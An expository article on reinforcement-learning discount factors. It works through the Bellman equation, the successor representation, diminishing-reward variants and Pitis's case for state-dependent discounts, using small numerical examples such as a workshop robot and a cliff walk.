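# Successor representations as an alternative to per-step discounting: time steps, elicitation and the human evidence

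## What does a discount factor do in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how agents learn by trial and error to collect reward. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or, in psychology, a person. An action can bring reward long after the agent takes it, so researchers need a way to weigh later rewards against earlier ones. They usually use a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number normally a little below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every time step the reward lies in the future. With γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 times as much as the same reward now.

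### States, actions and a small robot

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after each action, and a reward for each step. At every step, the agent observes its state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state.

Take a robot in a workshop with three states: corridor, charger and workbench. From the corridor it can head for the workbench or for the charger; at the workbench it can carry on working or leave. It earns a reward of 1 for each step at the workbench and nothing elsewhere. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions in each state. Suppose this robot's policy is to head for the workbench whenever it is in the corridor and to keep working once it gets there. The door sometimes sticks,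 a low battery sometimes sends the robot off to recharge, and recharging takes a variable time. With the policy settled, one table describes how the robot moves:

| From | To corridor | To charger | To workbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Charger | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Workbench | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The table assumes the Markov property, which means that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The robot therefore has the same 10% chance of running low on its first step at the workbench as on its fiftieth. Real batteries don't behave like that, but the state can be made more detailed to account for this, for instance by splitting "workbench" into "workbench, battery full" and "workbench, battery half empty". *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook, treats the property as a restriction on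 the state rather than on the world: the state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. The chapter's example is a robot that collects empty cans, and its state consists only of its battery level, high or low.

### Value and the Bellman equation

The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onward:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

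The E stands for an average over everything that might happen when the agent starts in s and follows π. Some authors label the first reward with time t and others with t + 1. De Asis and Sutton (2024) point out in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* that under both conventions the first reward gets full weight and discounting starts with the next one.

Everything after r₀ in the sum has a common factor of γ. Take it out, and what remains, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, is the same kind of sum begun one step later, so its expected value is just the value of whichever state comes next. Averaging over the possible next states gives

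V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s,s′) V(s′)

or, for all states at once, V = r + γPV, where r is the list of rewards and P is the table of transition probabilities. This is the Bellman equation. It replaces an infinite sum with a finite set of linear equations, one per state. For the robot at γ = 0.9 they are:

- V(corridor) = 0.9 × [0.2 V(corridor) + 0.8 V(workbench)]
- V(charger) = 0.9 × [0.5 V(corridor) + 0.5 V(charger)]
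- V(workbench) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.1 V(charger) + 0.9 V(workbench)]

The solution gives values of 7.01 for the corridor, 5.73 for the charger and 7.98 for the workbench. The charger gives no reward itself, so all of its value comes from leading back to the workbench. The workbench would have a value of 10 if the robot never had to leave it, so interruptions reduce its value by about 2.

Raising γ to 0.99 without changing anything about the workshop gives values of 75.0, 73.5 and 75.9. These are roughly ten times larger than before and proportionally closer together. The charger is worth 28% less than the workbench at γ = 0.9 but only 3% less at 0.99, because the robot's starting point matters little when the distant future counts for a lot.

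### What γ is for

In *Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey of the field, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore write that the discount factor γ can be interpreted as an interest rate, a probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick to keep an infinite sum bounded.

A discount factor γ below 1 keeps the total reward finite when a task never ends, as long as the rewards are bounded. Without discounting, a robot that earns 1 on every step forever and a robot that earns 1 on every second step both have infinite totals, so their totals can't rank them. With discounting, the first robot's total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. The second robot's total is 1/(1−γ²), or about 5.3.

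The discount factor γ can be read as an interest rate that expresses impatience. A factor of 0.99 amounts to interest of about 1% per step. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent that receives a single reward of 1 on reaching a goal. At γ = 0.99, the reward is worth 0.86 if the agent gets there in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent has a reason to hurry. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

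The discount factor can be read as a survival probability. If an agent does not discount, but the process ends with probability 1−γ after each step, the chance that the process is still running k steps from now is γᵏ. A reward due then contributes γᵏ times its size to the expected total, and adding up these contributions gives the discounted sum. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore behaves as though the process had a 1% chance of ending after every step.

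These readings share a formula but differ in where the value of γ would come from. A chance of termination is a fact about the world, which someone could estimate by counting how often such processes stop. Impatience is a preference, so only the person who holds it can supply the value. If γ is there to keep the sums finite, there may be no correct value. In practice, engineers often treat γ as a setting to tune. In *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2023) score their robot controllers on total undiscounted reward in short episodes, but their learning algorithms use discounted reward as a stand-in for that goal, with γ below 1 (0.99 in the baseline for one of them).

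The choice of discount factor γ matters because it can change which action is best. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with three actions whose discounted totals at γ = 0.9 are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5. Those totals fit a reward of 2 per step that begins after two steps, a reward of 10 per step that begins after five, and a reward of 11 per step that begins after six. At γ = 0.9 the stream of 10s is best. At γ = 0.2 the stream of 2s is best, because the others start too late to add much. The 11s overtake the 10s once 11γ exceeds 10, at about γ = 0.909. Moving γ from 0.90 to 0.91 therefore changes the best action, and it is hard to imagine anyone having a firm opinion about which of those two values matches their preferences.

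The same survey describes two ways to handle an endless future without discounting. An agent can add up reward over a fixed number of steps, or it can maximise average reward per step. The survey attributes the popularity of discounting largely to its more tractable mathematics.

### Effective horizon and half-life

Because γ is hard to picture, people usually translate it into a length of time. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) steps, is the total weight the discounted sum places on all steps. If γ is read as the probability of surviving each step, the effective horizon is also the expected number of steps before the process ends. The half-life, ln 2 / (−ln γ), is the number of steps after which a reward's weight has fallen to one half.

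| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight of a reward 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.90 |

The effective horizon is a rule of thumb, and rewards beyond it still count. If the reward is the same at every step, the share of the discounted total that comes after n steps is γⁿ. At the effective horizon, this share is between 35% and 37% for the factors in the table.

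The table also shows that small changes in γ have a large effect on the horizon when γ is close to 1. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the horizon by ten, and so does raising it from 0.99 to 0.999.

### A discount per step, not per second

All these lengths are in steps, and a step has no fixed duration. Sutton and Barto say that time steps need not be equal intervals of real time. They can be successive stages of decision-making, and an action can be as small as setting a motor's voltage or as large as going to graduate school. The same γ of 0.99 corresponds to very different spans of real time in those two cases.

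Where each step does stand for a fixed length of physical time δ, the conversion is

γ = exp(−ρδ)

with ρ (rho) the discount rate, the amount of discounting per unit of physical time. (Sutton and Barto use "discount rate" for γ itself, which is a regular source of confusion.) Suppose a reward should lose a tenth of its weight every second. With one-second steps, γ = 0.9 and ρ = −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 per second. Now let the robot act every half-second. Two steps must together produce the same factor of 0.9, so each must contribute √0.9 ≈ 0.949. A designer who cuts the step in half and leaves γ at 0.9 has, without meaning to, built an agent that discounts a full second by 0.81.

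| Step length | γ that keeps 0.9 per second | Its horizon in seconds | Horizon in seconds if γ stays at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 s | 0.949 | 9.7 | 5 |
| 0.1 s | 0.990 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 s | 0.999 | 9.5 | 0.1 |

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, distinguish algorithmic time, which counts steps, from physical time. If γ stays constant while the steps get shorter, the physical horizon shrinks towards zero and the agent becomes more and more short-sighted. They also multiply the reward by the step length, since otherwise an agent that acts twice as often would collect twice the reward per second.

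When a robot takes many steps per second, people can't easily tell from its per-step discount factor whether its preference for earlier rewards is strong or weak. De Asis and Sutton note that a discount factor of 0.5 per second, which is severe by everyday standards, becomes about 0.98 per step for a robot that samples every 30 milliseconds.

During one training run of OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997. It described this as raising the half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes. Converting γ to seconds requires the length of a step. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the game runs at 30 frames per second and the agent acts on every fourth frame, so a step lasts about 0.133 seconds. A factor of 0.998 therefore has a half-life of 346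 steps, or 46 seconds, and 0.9997 has one of about 2,310 steps, or 308 seconds. If the agent had acted on every frame with the same 0.9997, the half-life would have been 77 seconds.

Berner and colleagues put the length of a game at roughly 20,000 steps. At the start of the game, a reward on the last step has a weight of about 0.0025 with γ = 0.9997, but only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ with γ = 0.998.

The conversion formula gives the objective the agent should have when the step changes, but a learning algorithm may still do poorly with the converted γ. Farrahi and Mahmood trained a simulated robot arm to reach for targets, starting with 16-millisecond steps and γ = 0.99, then varied the step from 4 to 64 milliseconds. Converting γ and a related decay parameter improved performance at the longer steps but worsened it at the shorter ones, perhaps because the estimates from which the algorithm learns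 become noisier. Farrahi and Mahmood ended up applying the conversion only when the step grew. So a γ found in a working system may reflect the designer's time preference, the step length, the quirks of the algorithm, or some unknown mixture of these.

### Pitis's suggestion

In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) allowed the discount to vary with the state and action. Rather than asking people for these individual discounts, Pitis proposed asking for the accumulated occupancies of the successor representation, meaning the discounted time an agent expects to spend in each state. Pitis gave three reasons: occupancies do not depend on how finely a model divides time, changes in them affect value in proportion to reward, and people seem to store predictions of this kind. Pitis conjectured that occupancies "may be easier and more effective" to elicit and use,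 but the idea takes up one paragraph of a theoretical paper that leaves empirical tests to future work.

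## How does the successor representation separate value into occupancy and reward?

Dayan (1993) introduced the successor representation in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, long before Pitis's suggestion. Its purpose was to describe states better to a learning algorithm, not to ask people for their preferences. An agent in a large environment can't visit every state often enough to learn each value separately, so it has to apply what it learns about one state to similar ones. Dayan argued that two states are similar, for this purpose, when similar states tend to follow them.

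*Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, modelled on Dayan's, of an agent that moves around a grid with walls and knows its coordinates. Two points on either side of a wall have similar coordinates but may be many steps apart. If there is a reward on the far side, an agent that generalises by coordinates will overestimate the value of standing on the near side. The successor representation avoids this by describing each state with a list of how often the agent can expect to visit every state from there, with earlier visits counting for more.

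### From one-step probabilities to occupancy

For a given policy, these lists form a matrix M with one row per starting state. The entry M(i,j) is the occupancy of state j, meaning the expected discounted number of visits to j when the agent starts in i.

M follows from the table of transition probabilities P. At the start, the agent is in state i for certain, which corresponds to the identity matrix I (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). One step later, the chance of being in j is P(i,j). Two steps later it is the matching entry of P², because multiplying P by itself adds up the chances of all two-step routes from i to j. Discounting each step and adding everything up gives

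M = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + …

This is the matrix version of the geometric series 1 + γ + γ² + …, and it has a similar closed form. If you multiply the series by I − γP, every term except I cancels. So M is the inverse of that matrix:

M = (I − γP)⁻¹

The expected reward k steps ahead is Pᵏr, where r is the list of rewards for each state. The value is therefore

V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + … = Mr

or, for a single state, V(i) = Σ M(i,j) r(j). The Bellman equation gives the same answer, since V = r + γPV rearranges to (I − γP)V = r. All the information about where the agent goes, and how soon, is in M. All the information about what each state pays is in r.

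For the workshop robot at γ = 0.9, M is:

| Starting in | Corridor | Charger | Workbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 1.85 | 1.15 | 7.01 |
| Charger | 1.51 | 2.76 | 5.73 |
| Workbench | 0.72 | 1.31 | 7.98 |

A row shows what follows from a state. From the corridor, the robot can expect 7.01 discounted steps at the workbench and 1.15 at the charger. A column shows how strongly each state leads to a given state. The workbench column equals the robot's values because the robot earns 1 per step at the workbench and nothing elsewhere. Pitis (2018), in *Source Traces for Temporal Difference Learning*, calls a column a source trace and uses it to apply what is learned at one state to all the states that might lead there.

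M also has a Bellman equation of its own:

M = I + γPM

The visits to j consist of one visit now, if the agent is already in j, plus the discounted visits it can expect from the next state. For the robot's visits to the workbench from the corridor, this gives 0.9 × (0.2 × 7.01 + 0.8 × 7.98) = 7.01. Pitis notes that each column of M is the value function of an imaginary task that gives a reward of 1 in state j and nothing elsewhere. An agent can therefore learn M with the methods it would use to learn values, such as temporal-difference learning, which compares a long-run prediction with the next observation plus the next prediction.

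Each row of M adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for the robot. The agent is in exactly one state at every step, so the visits k steps ahead contribute γᵏ in total, however the agent moves. The row total is the effective horizon, and the policy only determines how it is divided among the states. The successor representation therefore still contains the discount factor, and anyone who knows a complete row can work out γ from its sum.

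Each row of (1−γ)M adds up to 1, so it is a probability distribution. If we read γ as a survival probability, (1−γ)M(i,j) is the probability that an agent starting in state i is in state j when the process ends. For a robot that starts in the corridor, these probabilities are 18% for the corridor, 11% for the charger and 70% for the workbench.

Some papers count visits only from the next time step on. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) do this in *Predictive representations*, so their matrix is P(I − γP)⁻¹. Its rows also add up to 1/(1−γ), but its entries are different.

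### A case small enough to do by hand

Pitis uses an example with two states, here A and B. Wherever the agent is, it has an equal chance of being in A or B at the next step, so P = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]]. Multiplying this P by itself gives P again, so the series for M reduces to I + (γ + γ² + …)P. At γ = 0.5 the bracket adds up to 1, and

M = I + P = [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1.5]]

The agent can expect 1.5 discounted visits to the state it starts in, including the present one, and 0.5 to the other state. Each row sums to 2, or 1/(1−0.5).

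Let A pay 2 and B pay nothing. Then V(A) = 1.5 × 2 = 3 and V(B) = 0.5 × 2 = 1. Now let the reward in B rise from 0 to 4. The new values are the old ones plus 4 times the B column of M:

- V(A) = 3 + 4 × 0.5 = 5
- V(B) = 1 + 4 × 1.5 = 7

These values satisfy the Bellman equation. The average of 5 and 7 is 6, half of that is 3, and adding the immediate rewards of 2 and 4 gives 5 and 7. In general, if the reward in state j changes by Δr, each state's value changes by Δr times that state's entry in column j of the successor matrix. With a thousand states, the update takes a thousand multiplications and a thousand additions.

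### Changing the rewards, the policy or the workshop

The separation is most useful when only the rewards change. Suppose the robot's owner starts to subtract 0.5 from its reward for every step spent recharging. Subtracting half the charger column from the old values gives 6.43 for the corridor, 4.35 for the charger and 7.33 for the workbench. The robot needs no new experience to work this out. If it had stored only the old values, it couldn't have told how much recharging to expect from each state.

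However, M is specific to one policy. Suppose the owner changes the reward to 1 per step at the charger and 0 at the workbench. The stored M gives the corridor a value of 1.15, which is correct for a robot that still heads for the workbench. But if heading for the charger succeeds 80% of the time, as heading for the workbench does, the corridor's value would be 5.67 for a robot that always headed for the charger. We can't calculate that value from the stored M, because its occupancies are for a robot that heads for the workbench.

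These estimates may still be enough to get the next decision right. A common variant of M has separate entries for each action and predicts the visits that follow if the agent takes that action once and then returns to its usual policy. If the robot tries once to reach the charger from the corridor, the predicted occupancy of the charger is 2.19, compared with 1.15 if it heads to the workbench. The robot would choose the charger, but it would badly underestimate how well it could do by sticking with the new plan. Carvalho and colleagues likewise describe such estimates as a good first guess after a change in reward.

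A change in the transitions takes more work to handle. Suppose someone fixes the workshop door, so that the robot always gets from the corridor to the workbench in one step. This changes only two entries of P, from 0.2 to 0 and from 0.8 to 1, but it changes all nine entries of M, because the robot can eventually pass through the corridor from any starting point. For example, the expected occupancy of the workbench from the charger rises from 5.73 to 5.95. M has no separate entry for the door, so the robot has to relearn M or recompute it from P.

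An agent can depend less on a single policy by storing occupancies for several. Carvalho and colleagues illustrate this with a household agent that knows how to open a drawer and how to open a fridge. It predicts how much it will encounter features such as forks or milk under each policy, rather than how often it will visit every state of the kitchen. If someone asks for milk, the agent weights these predictions by the new reward and chooses the fridge. More generally, it can take whichever action has the highest value under any of its stored policies. If the predictions are accurate and rewards are weighted sums of the features, the agent does at least as well as it would by following any one of those policies.

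Current "behaviour foundation models" extend this to a whole family of policies. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as learning occupancies and policies together, before anyone specifies a reward. Each policy has a code, which is a list of numbers. When a new reward arrives, a linear regression on sample rewards finds the code for a policy the model has already learned. This works perfectly only if the reward is a weighted sum of the model's learned features, a condition that *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) gives for the policy to be optimal. The occupancies also have to be right, which is hard when the problem is too large to store in a small table. *Geometric Time Score Estimators* (2026) reports that existing methods can be ineffective even in simple control tasks because they model occupancy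 inaccurately.

### Between model-based and model-free methods

Reinforcement-learning researchers divide methods into model-based and model-free. A model-based agent stores a one-step model of the world, here P and r, and computes values from it when it has to decide. A model-free agent stores the values themselves (or a policy) and looks them up. The successor representation falls between the two because the agent stores long-run predictions but combines them with rewards only when it needs a value.

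| | Model-based | Successor representation | Model-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent stores | One-step transitions and rewards | Occupancies and rewards | Values |
| Work at decision time | Simulate or solve | One weighted sum per action | Look up |
| After a reward changes | Correct the reward and recompute | Correct the reward; values for the old policy are right at once | Relearn the values |
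| After a transition changes | Correct the transition and recompute | Relearn the occupancies | Relearn the values |

Valuing an action with the successor representation can take much less computation than value iteration, a standard model-based method. Each sweep of value iteration takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 1,000 states and four actions, that is about four million, and the method needs many sweeps. With stored occupancies, valuing one action takes 1,000 multiplications. This comparison somewhat overstates the successor representation's advantage, because value iteration finds the best policy for every state, while the weighted sum only evaluates an existing policy.

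The successor representation was attractive as a theory of the brain because it allows decisions with little computation while keeping some flexibility. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) built on it in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* to explain how model-based behaviour could arise from temporal-difference learning. The theory is testable because the three kinds of agent should fail after different changes, and the revaluation experiments of 2017 used these differences.

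### Rewards that shrink with repetition

The formula V = Mr assumes that a state gives the same reward on every visit, but many rewards change from one visit to the next. A bush has less fruit after someone has picked from it, and a second ice cream is usually less enjoyable than the first.

Some rewards are available only once. Moskovitz, Wilson and Sahani (2021), in *A First-Occupancy Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, compare a policy that reaches a goal slowly and keeps returning to it with one that reaches it quickly and never returns. Suppose γ is 0.9, the slow policy arrives after ten steps and stays, and the quick one arrives after three steps and leaves. Their discounted occupancies of the goal are 3.49 and 0.73, so multiplying occupancy by reward favours the slow policy. If only the first visit is rewarded, the true values are 0.35 and 0.73 times the reward, and the quick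 policy is about twice as good.

The state could include a record of which rewards the agent has collected, but each such reward would double the number of states, so twenty would multiply it by about a million. Moskovitz, Wilson and Sahani instead replace occupancy with the first-visit factor, the expected discount accumulated by the time the agent first reaches a state.

*A State Representation for Diminishing Rewards* (Moskovitz, Hromadka and colleagues, 2023) models rewards that can shrink with repeated visits to a state. State j gives a reward of r(j) on the first visit, λr(j) on the second, λ²r(j) on the third and so on, with λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the reward never shrinks, and at λ = 0 only the first visit gives a reward.

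They prove that no Bellman equation for these rewards can use only values and immediate rewards. For example, suppose a forager picks some fruit from a bush and walks on. The value of the next place, calculated as if every bush were full, is now too high because the picked bush will yield less next time. The size of the error depends on how much of that value comes from returning to that bush, which can't be worked out from a single total.

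Their repair, the λ representation, keeps a separate entry for each state. Its entry Φ(i,j) is the expected discounted number of visits to j, with each visit after the first counting λ times as much as the one before. It has two rules:

- If i and j differ, Φ(i,j) = γ Σ P(i,k) Φ(k,j).
- If the agent is already in j, Φ(j,j) = 1 + λγ Σ P(j,k) Φ(k,j).

The extra λ in the rule for Φ(j,j) shrinks all later visits to j once the agent has made one. Value is again a product, V = Φr, where r now lists the rewards for a first visit. In the example with states A and B, where A pays 2 and B pays nothing, the results are:

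| λ | Φ for the starting state | Φ for the other state | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.67 |

For a single policy with a finite number of states, Φ can be calculated from an exact M if λ is known. Let g be the expected discount between one visit to j and the next, counting zero if the agent never returns. An agent in j can expect 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1−g) discounted visits to it, which is the diagonal entry M(j,j). With diminishing rewards, the sum becomes 1/(1−λg). In the example, 1/(1−g) = 1.5, so g is one third, and λ = 0.5 gives 1.2, as in the table. Every entry in column j shrinks by the same proportion. Multiplying M directly by r leaves out this correction. The correction is larger for policies that return to a state soon and often, so omitting it can put policies in the wrong order.

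Moskovitz and colleagues tested this in a simulated building with four rooms, three rewards that halved with each visit, and four ready-made policies that the agent could combine. Agents that assumed λ = 0.5 collected the most reward over 50 episodes. Those that assumed λ = 1, as the ordinary successor representation does, stayed too long in places they had depleted, and those that assumed λ = 0 left too early.

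The λ representation also has limits. It calculates future value as if the agent had never visited any of the rewarding states, so the agent needs a separate record of what it has already used up. It also assumes that rewards never recover within an episode, although fruit grows back and people get hungry again. Finally, its entries don't add up across states as ordinary occupancies do. The total time spent in the kitchen and the pantry is the sum of the time spent in each, but if both rooms satisfy the same appetite, adding their entries overstates what the visits are worth.

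## Why is it hard to state preferences as a discount on each step?

So far, the same γ has applied to every step, whatever the robot was doing. Pitis concluded that a rational person's preferences don't have to take that form, after starting from conditions on preferences and working out what kind of discounting follows from them.

### Seven axioms and the equation they imply

The preferences are over prospects. A prospect is a starting state and a complete policy, which may depend on everything that happens along the way. Pitis used prospects rather than finished trajectories because a trajectory shows only what happened. To judge a walk that risked a fall, we'd also have to know how the walker would have coped with falling. These preferences must not depend on the time or on earlier events. If they do, the relevant history has to be included in the state.

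Four of the axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk. They apply to lotteries, which yield each of several prospects with some probability. Asymmetry rules out preferring lottery p to lottery q and q to p at once, and negative transitivity rules out cycles. Under independence, someone who prefers p to q also prefers a coin toss between p and a third lottery r to the same toss between q and r. Under continuity, no prospect is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. Together, these axioms imply that each prospect can be given a utility U so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. These utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit.

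Two more axioms connect one step to the next. The first, irrelevance of unrealizable actions, requires a person to be indifferent between policies that differ only in situations that can't arise. The second, dynamic consistency, requires that the plan they prefer before taking an action is still the one they prefer just after taking it, before they see where it led.

The last axiom, horizon continuity, concerns an agent that follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another. As n grows, the utility of doing this must approach the utility of following the first policy forever.

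To get from here to a discount, fix a state s and an action a, and consider every policy Π the agent could follow afterwards. We can score these policies by U(s,aΠ), the utility of taking a and then following Π, or by E[U(s′,Π)], the expected utility of following Π from the next state. By dynamic consistency, both scores put the policies, and lotteries over them, in the same order. But two expected-utility scales that agree about every lottery can differ only in their zero and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. So one score is a constant plus a positive multiple of the other:

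U(s,aΠ) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) E[U(s′,Π)]

The constant is the reward and the multiplier is the discount. This is the Bellman equation, except that the axioms don't require the discount to be the same for every state and action.

Philosophers and economists have long disputed some of these axioms, especially independence and dynamic consistency. These disputes do little to support fixed discounting, because preferences with a fixed γ below 1 satisfy all seven axioms.

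### The cliff example

Pitis illustrates the difference with an agent that walks forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. It can jump down one level per step but can't climb back up. Suppose someone assigns these utilities:

| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the low path forever | 100 |
| Stay on the middle path forever | 0 |
| Stay on the high path forever | 50 |
| From the middle path, jump down at once | 80 |
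| From the middle path, wait one step, then jump | 70 |
| From the high path, jump down at once, then jump again | 70 |
| From the high path, wait one step, then do the same | 60 |

Nothing in the table looks irrational, but a discount of γ = 0.9 per step does not reproduce it. On the high path, waiting and then jumping is worth 60 and jumping immediately is worth 70, so the reward for waiting must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. An agent that waits forever collects −3 per step, for a discounted total of −3/(1 − 0.9) = −30. On the middle path, the reward for waiting is 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, for a total of −20. Waiting forever should be worth 50 on the high path and 0 on the middle path, so the model gets both values wrong and reverses their order.

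No other γ below 1 fixes this. The two rewards are 60 − 70γ and 70 − 80γ, and dividing each by 1 − γ gives

- high path forever: 70 − 10/(1−γ)
- middle path forever: 80 − 10/(1−γ)

The middle path comes out exactly 10 ahead whatever γ is.

With a fixed γ, waiting one step moves the agent a fraction 1 − γ of the way from the utility of jumping now to the utility of never jumping. One wait lowers utility by 10 on both paths, so a fixed γ would require the whole distance to be the same on both. In the table, the distance is 20 on the high path (from 70 to 50) and 80 on the middle path (from 80 to 0). One wait covers half the distance on the high path and an eighth of it on the middle path. The only values that fit are Γ = 0.5 with a reward of 25 for waiting on the high path, and Γ = 0.875 with a reward of 0 for waiting on the middle path. The other three moves can all have a discount of 0.9.

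The example depends on the model having only three states. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough on their own if the reward may depend on the agent's whole history. The reward for each step is then the change in utility it brings. But calculating this reward can require a complete memory of the past, so in practice the choice is between a more complicated state and a more complicated discount.

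### Variable discounts in practice

Engineers had practical reasons to vary the discount before anyone derived a varying discount from axioms in this way. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, attached a discount between 0 and 1 to each transition. A discount of 0 marks the end of an episode, so the same equations can cover tasks that end and tasks that don't.

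One of White's examples is a simulated taxi that loses 1 point on most steps and a little more for turning. The penalty for turning doubles when a passenger is aboard. The discount is 0.99 on ordinary steps. If the discount at the pickup is 0, the taxi reaches the passenger with as few turns as possible, but then has to make turns at the doubled penalty, and scores −8. If it is 0.1, the taxi gives some weight to the rest of the trip, approaches from a better direction and scores −7.7. White picked these discounts because they lead to good driving, and they don't describe anyone's impatience.

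### Discounts above 1

In Pitis's equation, Γ has to be positive but can exceed 1, as long as there is discounting in the long run. Suppose that whenever the agent tries to stay on the high path, it has a 50% chance of slipping to the middle path, from which it jumps down. Let Γ for this risky step be 1.2, and leave the other numbers alone. The utility X of this plan satisfies

X = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5X + 0.5 × 80)

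so X = 182.5. An agent that never slipped would collect 25 + 1.2 × 25 + 1.44 × 25 + …, which is infinite, but the probability of never slipping is zero.

Earlier axioms by the economists Meyer and Epstein led to the same equation but capped the discount at 1, because they required every conceivable trajectory to have bounded utility. Pitis considers this too strict, since a chess player, for example, doesn't need an opinion about a game in which someone plays the same pawn move forever.

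The successor representation carries over. For a given policy, let Γ now stand for a diagonal matrix that holds the discount for each state. Then

M = (I − ΓP)⁻¹ = I + ΓP + (ΓP)² + …

and utility is again M times the list of rewards. The series only makes sense if (ΓP)ⁿ shrinks to zero, and horizon continuity ensures that it does. If the agent follows its policy for n steps and then switches, its utility differs from that of never switching by (ΓP)ⁿ times the original difference between the two policies. This must vanish for every policy the agent could switch to. If those policies differ in enough ways (technically, if their lists of utilities span the whole space), then (ΓP)ⁿ itself has to vanish.

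Economists use a similar condition. *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (2019) calls it "eventual discounting" and ties it to the spectral radius, the factor by which each multiplication by a matrix eventually grows or shrinks a vector. The condition is more likely to fail when discount factors are high on average, volatile or slow to change. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) gives similar conditions for discounts that depend on the state, the action and the next state. Neither work requires every discount to be below 1.

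For the agent that risks slipping, the high path's row of M has 2.5 for the high path, 1.5 for the middle path and 13.5 for the low path. With rewards of 25, −10 and 10, these give 62.5 − 15 + 135 = 182.5, as before. But this row adds up to 17.5, while the other two rows each add up to 10. With a constant γ, every row has the same total. The agent can expect to spend only two steps on the high path, yet its discounted occupancy there is 2.5. When Γ exceeds 1, occupancy is no longer the time an agent spends somewhere with later time counting for less, so it is harder to explain to the person who has to supply it.

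### Why Γ is awkward to ask for

Pitis sees two difficulties with Γ. It depends on the length of the time step, and small changes in it can have large effects.

Like γ, Γ depends on the length of the time step. A discount factor of 0.9 per year is about 0.991 per month. A constant γ can be converted with a formula, but a variable discount may have no unique conversion. Suppose the jump from the high path to the middle path has a discount of 0.9, and we split it into a step to the edge and a drop. The two new discounts must multiply to 0.9, but they could be 0.949 and 0.949, 1 and 0.9, or 1.2 and 0.75, with the rewards adjusted to match. If the agent can only drop once it reaches the edge, all of these give the same utilities for the original plans, so a person has no basis for choosing among them. If the agent can turn back at the edge, the choice matters, but the original preferences didn't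 cover turning back. Either way, the person has to make new judgements whenever someone refines the model, unless the two halves of a split step share the same state and action. In that case, they must also share the same Γ, which is the square root of the old one. Measuring occupancy in physical time is supposed to avoid the need for new judgements.

The other difficulty is sensitivity. A reward of 1 on every step is worth 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.990 and 111.1 at γ = 0.991. To see how this depends on γ, take V = r/(1−γ), whose derivative is r/(1−γ)². The elasticity, meaning the percentage change in value for a 1% change in γ, is then

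(dV/dγ) × (γ/V) = γ/(1−γ)

| γ | Value of 1 per step | Elasticity | Value if γ rises by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.004 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 10.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 111.1 |
| 0.998 | 500 | 499 | 1,000 |

If you knew only that someone's γ lay between 0.985 and 0.995, the stream could be worth anything from 67 to 200. As with the earlier streams of 10s and 11s, this can change which option is best. For example, an immediate payment of 105 is worth more than the stream at γ = 0.990 but less at γ = 0.991.

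A discount that varies by state has the same problem at each state. Raising the discount at state j by a small amount ε raises the utility of state i by about ε × M(i,j) × (the expected utility after a step from j), so the effect is largest at states where the agent spends a lot of time. For the workshop robot at γ = 0.9, raising the discount to 0.91 at the workbench alone increases the workbench's value by 8%, from 7.98 to 8.65.

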